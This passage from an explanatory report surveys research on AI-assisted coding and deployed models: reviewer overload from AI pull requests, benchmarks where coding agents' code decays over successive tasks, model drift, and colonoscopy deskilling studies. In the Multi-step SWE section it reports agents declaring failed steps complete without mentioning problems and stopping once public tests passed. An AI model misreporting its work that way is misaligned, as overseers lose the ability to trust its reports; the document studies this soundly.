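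Developers can also fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. Pull requests that fixed bugs grew faster than any other kind, to 2.6 times their earlier level at April 2026 usage, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall. Developers may have been clearing old bugs or repairing faults that AI had just introduced, but the data don't show which bugs were new.

He and colleagues tried to settle this by looking at what developers did after merging a pull request. Within seven days, developers who had merged AI-written changes were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than those who had merged other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. The difference of about half a point could easily be chance. The test counts only fixes by the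 original author within two weeks at most, so it would miss repairs by a colleague or a fault that surfaced three months later.

*Echoes of AI* (2026), a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues, provides better evidence that AI-assisted code can be sound. It reports no maintainability penalty when later developers built on code that others had written with AI assistance. This counts against the idea that AI leaves every piece of code in worse condition. Such an experiment is less informative about what happens when a company triples its changes and its reviewers can't keep up. In the example of the project that added 4,000 lines in a month, each line was as good as before, but the owners still had 150 more warnings to deal with.

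The automated reviews might also have caught the faults that people used to catch. By the end of the period they covered 84% of changes, close to the 89% that people had reviewed at the start. If AI reviewers find faults as well as people do, then maintenance shifted from people to AI without declining, and the revert rate should have stayed flat. If they miss faults that people would have caught, the rate may be flat only because those faults haven't led to reverts yet. He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate automated reviewers, so we can't tell from the company's figures which explanation is right.

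The company was well placed to benefit from the tools because it had generous tool budgets and many new projects. Adoption raised developers' output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. A company with mostly old code might therefore get less output for the same strain on its reviewers, or its reviewers might be under less strain because they receive fewer changes.

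### What reviewers reported in 2026

The company's records show whether a reviewer wrote a comment but not whether she had time to think. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Among those who had worked professionally before AI-assisted coding, 56% said keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier.

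The survey also asked whether particular problems had become more or less frequent. Between 242 and 317 people answered each of these questions.

| Problem | More frequent | Less frequent |
|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
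| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The same mistakes appeared in several pull requests | 24% | 32% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 20% | 47% |

The last two rows show improvements. AI tools can write a clear description of a change in seconds, which appears to help reviewers. But people can also submit a good description with code they don't understand, which is one reason reviewers may find the work harder even though the pull requests look better.

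Interviewees connected the pressure to what their managers counted. One mentioned having to merge three pull requests a week, and another said leaders who expected AI to finish a task in 40 minutes hadn't allowed time to review the code. A third said managers measured speed but not how many revisions a change needed. These are individual complaints, and the researchers chose interviewees mainly for their heavy review loads. Still, the complaints suggest that some developers experience review as unmeasured maintenance that takes time from work their employer rewards.

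Reviewers could also be using their time sensibly when they write fewer comments, since people don't need to comment on small errors if software can reliably find them. Newman and colleagues found that 71% of respondents had shifted their reviews towards larger questions, such as whether a change had the right design or was needed at all, while 14% disagreed. Of the respondents who used AI for reviewing, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse.

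However, developers can misjudge what AI does for them. In their Cursor paper, He and colleagues cite a controlled study in which experienced open-source developers were too optimistic about early-2025 tools, which didn't make them faster. In the 2026 survey, people who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than people who didn't, probably because overloaded reviewers are more likely to look for help.

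Only about 9% of the developers invited to take the survey gave usable answers, and those with strong feelings about review may have been more likely to reply. The comparisons also rely on people's memories of how review used to be. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found similar pressure in a wider range of organisations. Of the 239 practitioners surveyed in 31 countries, 77.8% reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. The researchers recruited partly from projects where AI agents were already submitting code, so this figure is probably higher than the industry-wide one.

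Respondents to this second survey were willing to review AI-written code when the author explained its purpose, kept it to a reasonable size, tested it and would remain responsible for it afterwards. Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls on reviewers when these things are missing. The author saves time by leaving them out, and her pull request still counts as one unit of output if it merges. The reviewer then has to work out the purpose of the change, which can take longer than reading the code.

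Open-source projects have begun to defend their reviewers' time. Xu and colleagues mention that cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws in January 2026 because AI-generated reports had overwhelmed its reviewers. According to research that Rahman and colleagues cite, 118 of 1,000 leading GitHub projects had a policy on AI contributions, and 74% of those policies required human involvement. Such policies may reduce contributions, so a project that adopts one could look less productive while it protects its maintainers.

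Review also trains people. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% of respondents agreed that their exchanges with code authors now felt less like opportunities for mentoring, and 19% disagreed. Several interviewees described writing comments that the author simply passed to an AI agent. A team could lose this training for years before it ran short of people able to review difficult changes. In the same survey, 43% agreed that review had become less useful for understanding their own codebase, and 38% disagreed.

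## Do AI coding agents leave code that is harder to maintain?

When reviewers read fewer changes closely, the next programmer, increasingly an AI agent, has to build on code that nobody checked well. The usual benchmarks for agents don't measure how well such code supports further work.

SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for coding agents, gives an agent a real problem report from a GitHub project and a copy of the project from just before the developers fixed the problem. Tests then check whether the agent's fix works. Every task starts from code that human developers wrote, so the agent never has to build on its own earlier changes. An agent that solves 80 out of 100 tasks scores 80%, even though its changes could have left every project slightly harder to change.

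### Agents that extend their own programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents write programs from scratch and then extend them as the requirements grew. The benchmark has 36 problems of three to eight stages each, with 196 stages in all. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for given text. Later stages add two more languages, searches that match code by its syntax, automatic fixes, and then another three languages. An agent that designs its first version only for Python has a lot to rewrite later. At each stage, the agent sees only the new requirements and its existing code, never the tests.

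Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once. Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in tangled functions. Each function has a mass:

**mass = CC × √(lines of code)**

Cyclomatic complexity (CC) is the number of independent paths through a function, and it grows with every branch or loop. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a CC above 10.

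Suppose a program has three functions. One has a CC of 12 and 36 lines, so its mass is 12 × √36 = 72. The others have masses of 20 and 8 and a CC well under 10. Erosion is 72 out of 100, or 0.72. If the programmer splits the big function into two with CCs of 6 and 7, erosion drops to zero. The cutoff therefore makes erosion change abruptly in small programs, although Orlanski and colleagues got similar results with cutoffs of 8 and 12.

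They tested 15 models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. No agent passed every test at every stage of any problem. GPT 5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of stages. Across all models, the share of stages at which the program passed its core tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, a program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 because Opus 4.7 handled each of seven command-line options with nearly identical code.

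The falling pass rate doesn't show that bad code caused the later failures. Searching by grammar is harder than searching for exact text, so an agent might fail the later stages even if it started from excellent code. The benchmark doesn't compare agents that start those stages from excellent code with agents that start from their own.

It does have a comparison with human code, from 473 open-source Python projects.

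| Code | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Human projects, latest version | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| All agents, ordinary prompt | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| GPT 5.5, ordinary prompt | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| GPT 5.5, told to avoid clutter | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The large gap between the first two rows probably overstates the difference between agents and people. Orlanski and colleagues wrote some of the 137 patterns after seeing what agents do, so the patterns may catch agents' bad habits more reliably than human ones. Verbosity also rose over time in 68% of the human projects, not far below the agents' 75.5%. It rose much more slowly in the human projects, but each step there is the gap between two sampled commits in a maintained project, while each step in the agents' data is a whole new feature in a young program.

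The last row suggests that much of the gap depends on what people ask for. The ordinary prompt was an instruction to satisfy the requirements, followed by "That is all you need to do." With a request for clean code added, GPT 5.5's erosion fell below the human average. Its share of fully solved stages also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%, though Orlanski and colleagues list only one run for each prompt. The clean-code prompt names some of the faults that the measures count, so part of the improvement may be cosmetic. In most cases, the code also started out better on these measures but still got worse from stage to stage at about the same rate.

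### The same task from two histories

Testing whether an agent's own code hinders its later work requires giving it the same task twice, once with its own earlier changes in place and once with the developers'. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. The researchers first applied the developers' changes in order and confirmed that the tests for earlier changes kept passing, except where a later change deliberately altered the behaviour. If an earlier test failed in the agent's version, the agent's work was therefore at fault.

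The researchers ran five coding systems, including Claude Code, with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, producing 1,996 pairs of runs on second and third tasks. Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own earlier code, and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. The gap was 14.0 points when success also required every earlier test to pass. On the first task, where both runs start from the same code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the gaps on later tasks.

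Pan and colleagues then split the pairs by whether the code that the agent inherited from itself already failed an earlier test.

| Code the agent inherited from itself | Pairs | Full success, developers' history | Full success, agent's history | Gap in full success | Gap on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
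| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Passes them, and the new task is still unsolved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

Full success means that the new task's tests and all earlier tests pass. Some of the large gap in the second row follows from this definition, since an agent that inherits a failure has to fix it, without being asked, to achieve full success. The last column doesn't have this problem, and the pairs with inherited failures account for about 92% of its 5.6-point gap.

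In one of the paper's examples, an old failure causes a new one. Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had to add a function to python_unidiff, a project that reads files listing changes to code. The function had to accept the list as a string. The developers had wrapped the string so that the program could read it like an open file. The agent split it into lines instead, which removed the line endings, and the code failed the hidden tests. The next task was to let another part of the program accept strings. The agent used the developers' method and passed when it started from their code, but when it started from its own, it found and reused its earlier line-splitting and failed for the same reason.

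Two-thirds of the inherited repositories failed earlier tests, but many of these failures came from unfinished work rather than from agents breaking working software. Agents solved only about 43% of the first tasks in these sequences, and in 28% of the inherited failures the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task. They also worked from instructions with a median length of 24 words and never saw the tests. A team with effective review would probably notice that the first bug was still there. The experiment is closer to an agent working unattended, with nobody sending its failures back.

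When the inherited code passed its earlier tests and the new task was still unsolved, the disadvantage disappeared. The gap in full success was +2.7 points (95% interval −0.5 to +6.1). Pan and colleagues conclude that such code is as good a starting point as the developers' own. This is slightly too strong, because the interval for the new task alone, −3.8 to +1.6, includes a modest disadvantage.

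### Does messy structure make the next task harder?

Orlanski and colleagues found that the structure of agents' code decays, but Pan and colleagues found that failing tests, rather than structure, explain why agents struggle with their own code. Pan's group examined six properties of each earlier change, including its size, its complexity and how many other parts of the program depended on it. None predicted when an agent would succeed starting from the developers' code but fail starting from its own.

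Only 36 cases of this kind remained after the researchers set aside inherited failures. The estimate for complexity is compatible with anything from a ninefold reduction in the odds of such a failure to a fivefold increase, so structure could matter a good deal without the study detecting it. Simpler changes were also associated with more cases in which an agent succeeded only from its own history, which is one sign that structure does matter. The study provides much stronger evidence that inherited failures do harm than that poor structure is harmless.

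However, SlopCodeBench has a similar finding on this question. The correlation between a program's erosion and the pass rate at the next stage was −0.018, practically zero, and the correlation between erosion and the next stage's cost was 0.167. Line count correlated more strongly with both, at −0.212 and 0.502. The two papers therefore disagree less than their headlines suggest. Erosion does increase as agents extend their own programs, but it barely predicts whether the agent's next change will work. It is slightly better at predicting cost, which is also part of system health, though line count predicts cost better still.

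The structure of an agent's own code also has less opportunity to cause problems in SWE-Maintain than in SlopCodeBench. In SWE-Maintain, the median project has 1,744 lines and the median developer change touches 17. If agents' changes are about that size, an agent starting its third task has written roughly 34 lines, or 2% of the project. Two changes that small can't do much to the structure of a program that people designed. In SlopCodeBench, the agent wrote the whole program. The gap in SWE-Maintain did grow from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third, but three tasks are too few to tell whether it would keep growing. The study that found extra complexity in Cursor projects followed whole projects for months, so poor structure had more time to affect later work.

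Splitting the pairs by test results may also hide some structural harm. Suppose an agent's first change works but is so tangled that the agent breaks something while making its second. By the third task, Pan and colleagues would count the breakage as an inherited test failure, even though bad structure caused it.

Another example shows code debt that tests didn't catch at first. An agent had to make a scheduling program, parse_crontab, work under Python 3. The developers defined the names missing from Python 3 once for the whole file, while the agent rewrote only the lines its task used. The agent's version passed the tests for that task and the next. But code added later relied on the shared names, so 8 of the 10 tests for the third task failed.

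Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of debt directly in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* They took tasks from SWE-bench and three similar benchmarks and deleted the bodies of the functions each task involved. An agent rewrote them, and the researchers kept only versions that passed all the existing tests without also solving the task. An agent then attempted the original task twice, once on the rewritten functions and once on the developers'. According to Pan and colleagues, the results should hardly differ, because every version passed its tests.

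Agents nevertheless did worse on agent-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 points. In 454 cases an agent succeeded on only one version, and 64.3% of the time it was the human version. Most of the usual measures of size and complexity didn't explain which version the agent succeeded on, which agrees with both of the other studies. The best predictor in the code itself was a change in how it checked inputs or handled errors, which multiplied the odds that the agent would succeed only on the human version by 1.83. For example, an agent's function might return an empty value where the developers' version raised an error.

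This explanation covers only some of the failures, since an AI judge traced the failing test to one of these changes in about a fifth of the cases it examined. The models were also older, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Still, the result plausibly explains the conflict with SWE-Maintain. The worst drop was on SWE-Bench Pro, where tasks involve larger edits across several files of professional code. A big project has more places that depend on exactly how a function behaves, and its tests will miss some of them. The studies agree that static measures of structure poorly predict whether an agent's next change will succeed, but they disagree about how much assurance passing tests provide, which probably depends on how much behaviour the tests cover.

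### Newer models and longer sequences

The models in these experiments are no longer the strongest. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine newer ones, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 69 tasks of five to 15 steps each. Each step is a substantial job, such as upgrading a Lua interpreter from one version of the language to the next, with a limit of two to four hours. The agent starts each step from the code it left after the previous one, and most steps retest older behaviour.

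Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of its steps but completed every step in only 18.5% of its attempts, the best result of any model. If steps passed or failed independently, an agent with that pass rate would complete a typical eight-step task about 1% of the time. Successes therefore cluster heavily, and across all models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a pass and 14.1% of those that followed a failure.

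This looks like the inherited failures in SWE-Maintain, but over longer series of changes and with better models. Hard tasks also produce runs of failures, though, and Zeng and colleagues didn't run the later steps from a correct starting point for comparison, which they list as future work. Their results show that the newest agents still can't reliably carry a project through a long series of changes, but not how much of the trouble comes from the agents' own earlier code.

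The agents' final reports were unreliable about the state of the code. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the work as complete and mentioned no problem. Steps with such a report had failed 57% of the time overall, but only 26% of the time for Opus 5.5. Agents seldom ran out of time, and for six of the nine models, the typical failed step used between 24% and 37% of its time limit. They had an hour or more left to check their work, but most stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. In one task on web-page layout, two public tests covered a feature that the hidden tests checked 22 times. A Claude Fable 5.1 agent stopped after passing the public tests, although the feature was still faulty.

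### What maintainers think of code that passes its tests

All of these experiments judge the code by a later agent's success. People also have to read the code, at least in projects where a human approves each change, and they may object to things that no test detects. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 agent-written changes to SWE-bench tasks as they would review real ones, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each change. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR scaled the agents' results to this baseline.

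Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others had functional faults that the tests missed, such as breaking other parts of the code or not properly fixing the problem.

METR doesn't treat the result as a fixed limit on what agents can do, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers normally revise their work after review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. Evidence on later models is thinner. According to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the hardest tasks in a benchmark that applies maintainers' standards for merging. Those tasks are deliberately difficult, so the score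 doesn't mean that agents have got worse since METR's study.

Merge rates in real projects are harder to interpret. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of changes meant to make programs faster, reports that projects merged 41% of agents' changes and 80% of people's. But among changes that a reviewer had approved, the rates were 95% and 96%. Nearly all of the gap came from changes without an approval, where the rates were 12% and 61%. Trusted contributors can often merge their own work without approval, so the gap may reflect who submitted the change as much as how good it was.

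An earlier study of similar changes, *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025), found a smaller difference, with 57% of agents' changes merged and 65% of people's. Agents' and people's changes typically had about the same effect on complexity, but when agents added complexity, they sometimes added much more. The median time to merge was about two minutes for agents' changes and more than two and a half hours for people's. Two minutes is very little time for a person to read a change, so some of those merges are almost no evidence of what a careful maintainer would have thought.

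Passing tests can also give less assurance when the tests come with the agent's change. In *Merged, Not Measured*, 18 of 30 merged changes meant to speed up a program met the researchers' standard for a gain, while nine had no clear effect or made the program slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code. Such tests may still be useful for checking that a change didn't alter what the program does, but they can't show a maintainer that it got faster, however many of them the project collects.

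## Can a deployed AI model get worse while its performance numbers hold?

Software that nobody changes will usually keep passing its tests, but an unchanged AI model can become less accurate because its accuracy depends on how closely new cases resemble its training data. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will become seriously ill. If the hospital buys new scanners, changes how doctors record diagnoses or starts admitting older patients, the model's error rate can rise. Engineers call such a change in data or conditions model drift. Dealing with it takes maintenance, which a count of predictions doesn't measure.

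### The upkeep behind a prediction

Engineers at Google gave an early account of this work in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015). They warned that teams can build a useful prediction system quickly but commonly face massive maintenance costs afterwards. In a mature system, machine-learning code may make up at most 5% of the code, and the rest mainly moves data in and out. The upkeep consists of five main tasks.

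| Task | What people do | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Data checks | Confirm that each input still arrives and still means the same thing | A laboratory changes its units, and the model misreads every result |
| Labelling | Establish the true answer for recent cases | Nobody can calculate the model's current accuracy |
| Monitoring | Compare predictions with true answers, overall and by group | A decline continues until somebody complains |
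| Retraining | Fit the model to recent data and test it again | The model keeps applying patterns that no longer hold |
| Handling exceptions | Decide the cases that the model gets wrong or can't handle | Errors reach patients or customers |

Sculley and colleagues give an example of a missed data check. A company renumbers its products but leaves both the old and new numbers in the model's data, and the model still relies on the old numbers for some products. A year later, somebody deletes the code that supplies the old numbers without knowing the model uses them.

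Even a repair that makes data more accurate can make a model's predictions worse. If a hospital's thermometers read one degree too high, a model trained on their readings will have adjusted to the error. After a technician recalibrates the thermometers, the model still corrects for the old error and underestimates fevers.

Sculley and colleagues also warn that a team's speed isn't evidence of low technical debt, because the debt's full effects appear only over time. They recommend rewarding monitoring and simplification as much as gains in accuracy, which is close to what one would recommend based on Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

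*High Time for Pathology AI* advises hospital departments to set warning and stop thresholds in advance and, if accuracy falls, to look for the cause before retraining the model. Otherwise, retraining on images from a faulty scanner could hide the fault. *PRIME 2.0* (2025), a checklist for AI in heart imaging, says developers should repeat every pre-deployment test whenever they refine a model. But many institutions deploy AI without a sustainable way to monitor it, according to *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* (2026).

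### How models age without retraining

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, simulated what happens when nobody retrains a model. They used 32 datasets on weather, flight delays, hospital waiting times and share prices, and applied four standard types of model to each. In each simulated deployment, they trained a model on one year of data, tested it on later data and calculated a ratio:

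**relative error = mean squared error later / mean squared error at deployment**

A ratio of 2 means the average squared error has doubled. Vela and colleagues found that performance degraded in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. They had chosen datasets without abrupt changes and models that predicted well at first, so sudden shocks and poor initial models can't explain the result.

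Some models got worse gradually, but others performed well for a long time and then got worse suddenly, so early accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model will stay accurate. One neural network was accurate for about a year before its errors began to increase, while a simpler linear model stayed accurate on the same data.

The 91% figure is easy to overinterpret. Flight delays at 15 airports and the prices of 11 shares account for 26 of the 32 datasets, so the 128 combinations are far from independent. The models were also small and predicted numbers, and a language model could age differently. *High Time for Pathology AI* warns that the figure doesn't estimate how many pathology tools will degrade. The study that produced the figure also found, more usefully, that models can deteriorate substantially even when their data look stable.

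### True outcomes arrive late

A lender's model predicts whether each borrower will keep up repayments for the next 12 months. Suppose its accuracy is 90% for predictions made through the end of December and 80% for those made from January onwards. The lender can't check January's predictions until the following January, so its reports continue to show 90% for a year.

The decline then appears gradually if the lender reports an average over the latest 12 months of scored loans. The first report to include a weak month shows (11 × 90 + 80)/12, or 89.2%. Five months later the figure is 85%. By then the model has been making weaker predictions for 18 months, but the report shows only half of the decline.

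The lender can't count the good borrowers it turned away, because it doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. These errors never appear in the model's performance numbers. Sculley and colleagues call this kind of problem a direct feedback loop, because the model influences what data is available to train its next version.

The lender could check the model's inputs without waiting for outcomes. If applicants' incomes or debts suddenly look different, the model may have become less accurate. But Vela and colleagues found that some models stayed accurate while their data drifted, and others failed without any particular change in the data. A change in the inputs is a good reason to investigate, but it can't replace a measure of accuracy.

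### An average hides a failing group

Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 scans a month through a model, 900 from its main scanner and 100 from an older one. An update improves the model's performance on scans from the main scanner but worsens it on scans from the older one.

| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Main scanner, 900 scans | 855 (95%) | 873 (97%) |
| Older scanner, 100 scans | 90 (90%) | 72 (72%) |
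| All scans | 945 (94.5%) | 945 (94.5%) |

Overall accuracy is unchanged, but errors on the older scanner have risen from 10 to 28. If the hospital uses that scanner mainly at one clinic, that clinic's patients bear most of the harm.

Reporting accuracy for each group would reveal this decline, and Sculley and colleagues recommended something similar in 2015. But figures for small groups are noisy. If a hospital tracks 20 groups, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm every month, the chance of at least one each month is 64% (assuming the groups vary independently). Staff who investigate several false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

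Errors can also become more uneven without being concentrated in an obvious group. Vela and colleagues found models whose typical error stayed fairly low while the gap between their better and worse predictions widened. A hospital tracking only the median error would have missed this.

### Staff correct errors before anyone counts them

Suppose an insurer uses a model to process claims, and staff check its decisions before they go out. The model is right 95% of the time, and staff catch 80% of its errors. For every 100 claims, the model makes five errors and staff correct four, so delivered accuracy is 99%.

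Then the model's accuracy falls to 85%. It now makes 15 errors per 100 claims. Staff still catch 80% of them, so they correct 12 and miss three, and delivered accuracy is 97%. The general formula is:

**delivered accuracy = 1 − (1 − model accuracy) × (1 − share of errors caught)**

The model's accuracy has fallen by ten percentage points, but the accuracy of the delivered results has fallen by only two, from 99% to 97%. That may not look serious, but errors that reach customers have tripled, from one to three per 100 claims. Corrections have also tripled, from four to 12 per 100 claims. If each takes six minutes, the time staff spend on them has risen from 24 to 72 minutes per 100 claims. This repair work is hidden unless somebody records the corrections or the time.

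The result depends on how staff respond.

| Situation | Model accuracy | Corrections per 100 claims | Errors that reach customers | Delivered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 95% | 4 | 1 | 99% |
| Model declines, staff still catch 80% | 85% | 12 | 3 | 97% |
| Model declines, staff check harder | 85% | 14 | 1 | 99% |
| Model declines, staff have time for only eight corrections | 85% | 8 | 7 | 93% |
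| Model stays the same, staff check less | 95% | 2 | 3 | 97% |

In the third row, conscientious staff hide the decline completely. In the fourth, they run out of time and delivered accuracy drops sharply, as in the decompensating hospital ward.

The number of corrections can therefore be more informative than the delivered figure. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* (2026) lists frequent overrides as a warning sign, and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* (2026) recommends tracking override rates and how long users take to respond. But in the last row, corrections halve because staff have stopped looking carefully, and a manager could easily conclude that the model has improved.

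To tell these cases apart, the insurer has to recheck a random sample of finished claims to find out how many errors staff miss. It also has to keep the model's original answers. If corrections overwrite them, anyone who later calculates accuracy from the records will get 97% for a model that is right 85% of the time.

Removing the staff removes this evidence entirely. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) considers tools that would clear X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals could then no longer use their usual audits of disagreements, because no radiologist would have read the same X-rays. The paper suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the AI marked normal. Reports of harm would probably not be enough, according to the paper, since hospitals typically report few problems with medical devices.

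### Predictions that prompt prevention

A model can also look worse because people act on it successfully. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh drew attention to this problem in 2019. Suppose a model flags 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients as likely to deteriorate. Without extra care, 40 of those 100 would deteriorate, along with 18 of the other 900. Nurses give the flagged patients extra attention and prevent 30 of those 40 cases.

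| | No extra care | Extra care for flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 18 of 900 | 18 of 900 |
| Share of deteriorating patients whom the model had flagged | 69% | 36% |

The model appears to be right about only 10% of the patients it flags, down from 40%, and to miss most of the patients who deteriorate. But its predictions are as good as before, and 30 patients have avoided harm because of them.

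A model retrained on the new data may rate patients with the warning signs as fairly safe, because only 10% of them now deteriorate. If it stops flagging them, nurses will stop giving the extra care and the 40 cases will return.

The hospital can't assume that a bad figure means successful prevention, either. If the model deteriorates until only 20 of every 100 patients it flags are at risk, and nurses prevent half of those cases, the hospital again sees 10 cases per 100 flagged patients. Recording who received extra care would help the hospital tell whether the figure reflects prevention or a worse model. Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping some data free of the model's influence, but in a hospital that could mean withholding useful warnings about some patients.

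### What routine monitoring can catch

Researchers have developed many ways to detect drift. One is the CUSUM chart, which adds up small departures from the expected result. Suppose a clinic expects five errors a week and gets seven. A single week like that could easily be chance. The running excess after four such weeks is eight, which might trigger an alarm even though no week looked unusual. (Real charts usually subtract a small allowance each week so that ordinary variation doesn't build up.)

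*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026), which tests a monitoring service in simulation, describes several methods for detecting drift and notes that each typically covers only one part of the problem. It found few recent reports on monitoring systems in actual use. The evidence that software can detect drift is therefore stronger than the evidence that hospitals detect it in everyday work and respond in time.

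### When human skill declines

In the insurance example, delivered accuracy depended on the share of errors that staff caught. That share could fall if working with AI makes people worse at doing the task themselves.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) looked for such an effect at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The usual quality measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In late 2021, the clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and then used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors in the study had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

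| Examinations | Number | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, in the three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Detection was lower after AI was introduced than before, whether or not the AI was on, and the last two rows combined give a rate of 24.0%. A clinic that compared only those two rows would have concluded that AI raised detection by about three points. That gap is small enough to be chance, and after adjustment the difference between the first and third rows wasn't statistically significant either.

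Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors came to rely on the AI and searched less attentively without it. But the study had no comparison clinics that never adopted AI, and the clinics' workload rose at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose 74%, from 795 to 1,382, which a clinic that counted only procedures would have recorded as an improvement. The same 19 doctors may have been more rushed, and there was no record of how long they spent looking.

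The patients examined without AI were also younger in the second period, with a median age of 59 compared with 62 before, and older patients are much more likely to have adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age but only in two bands, under 60 and 60 or over, so they may not have removed all of its effect. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also urged caution about blaming AI alone.

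The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). If doctors did lose skill, they may have missed mostly smaller or less serious growths.

A larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm wide.

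| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection changed significantly between the first and last periods. For experienced doctors, the uncertainty ranges from a loss of roughly five percentage points to a gain of about two, so a modest loss is still possible. The less experienced doctors would normally have improved with practice over the roughly two-year study, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

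The two studies also tested different things. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it by the final period. Doctors might search less carefully while they are used to AI help and recover once they stop using it. The Norwegian study also excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it would have missed a decline limited to polyps that small.

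Other evidence is limited. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and others in which detection without AI held up after AI was introduced, but natural improvement over that time makes the result hard to interpret. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, studied only six doctors and report that those who trained with AI later performed better. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) found direct evidence of lost clinical skill in only one study, the Polish one.

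In a letter about that study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be redirecting their attention to other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this harmless if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when AI is unavailable or wrong. They recommend that doctors regularly practice without AI and that performance with and without it be reported separately. In a reply published with the letter, the Polish researchers agreed that the field needs better trials and described their own study as hypothesis-generating. The study gives hospitals a good reason to measure doctors' unaided skill, but it does not reliably estimate how much skill doctors will lose.

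### Anthropic's move of engineers to upkeep

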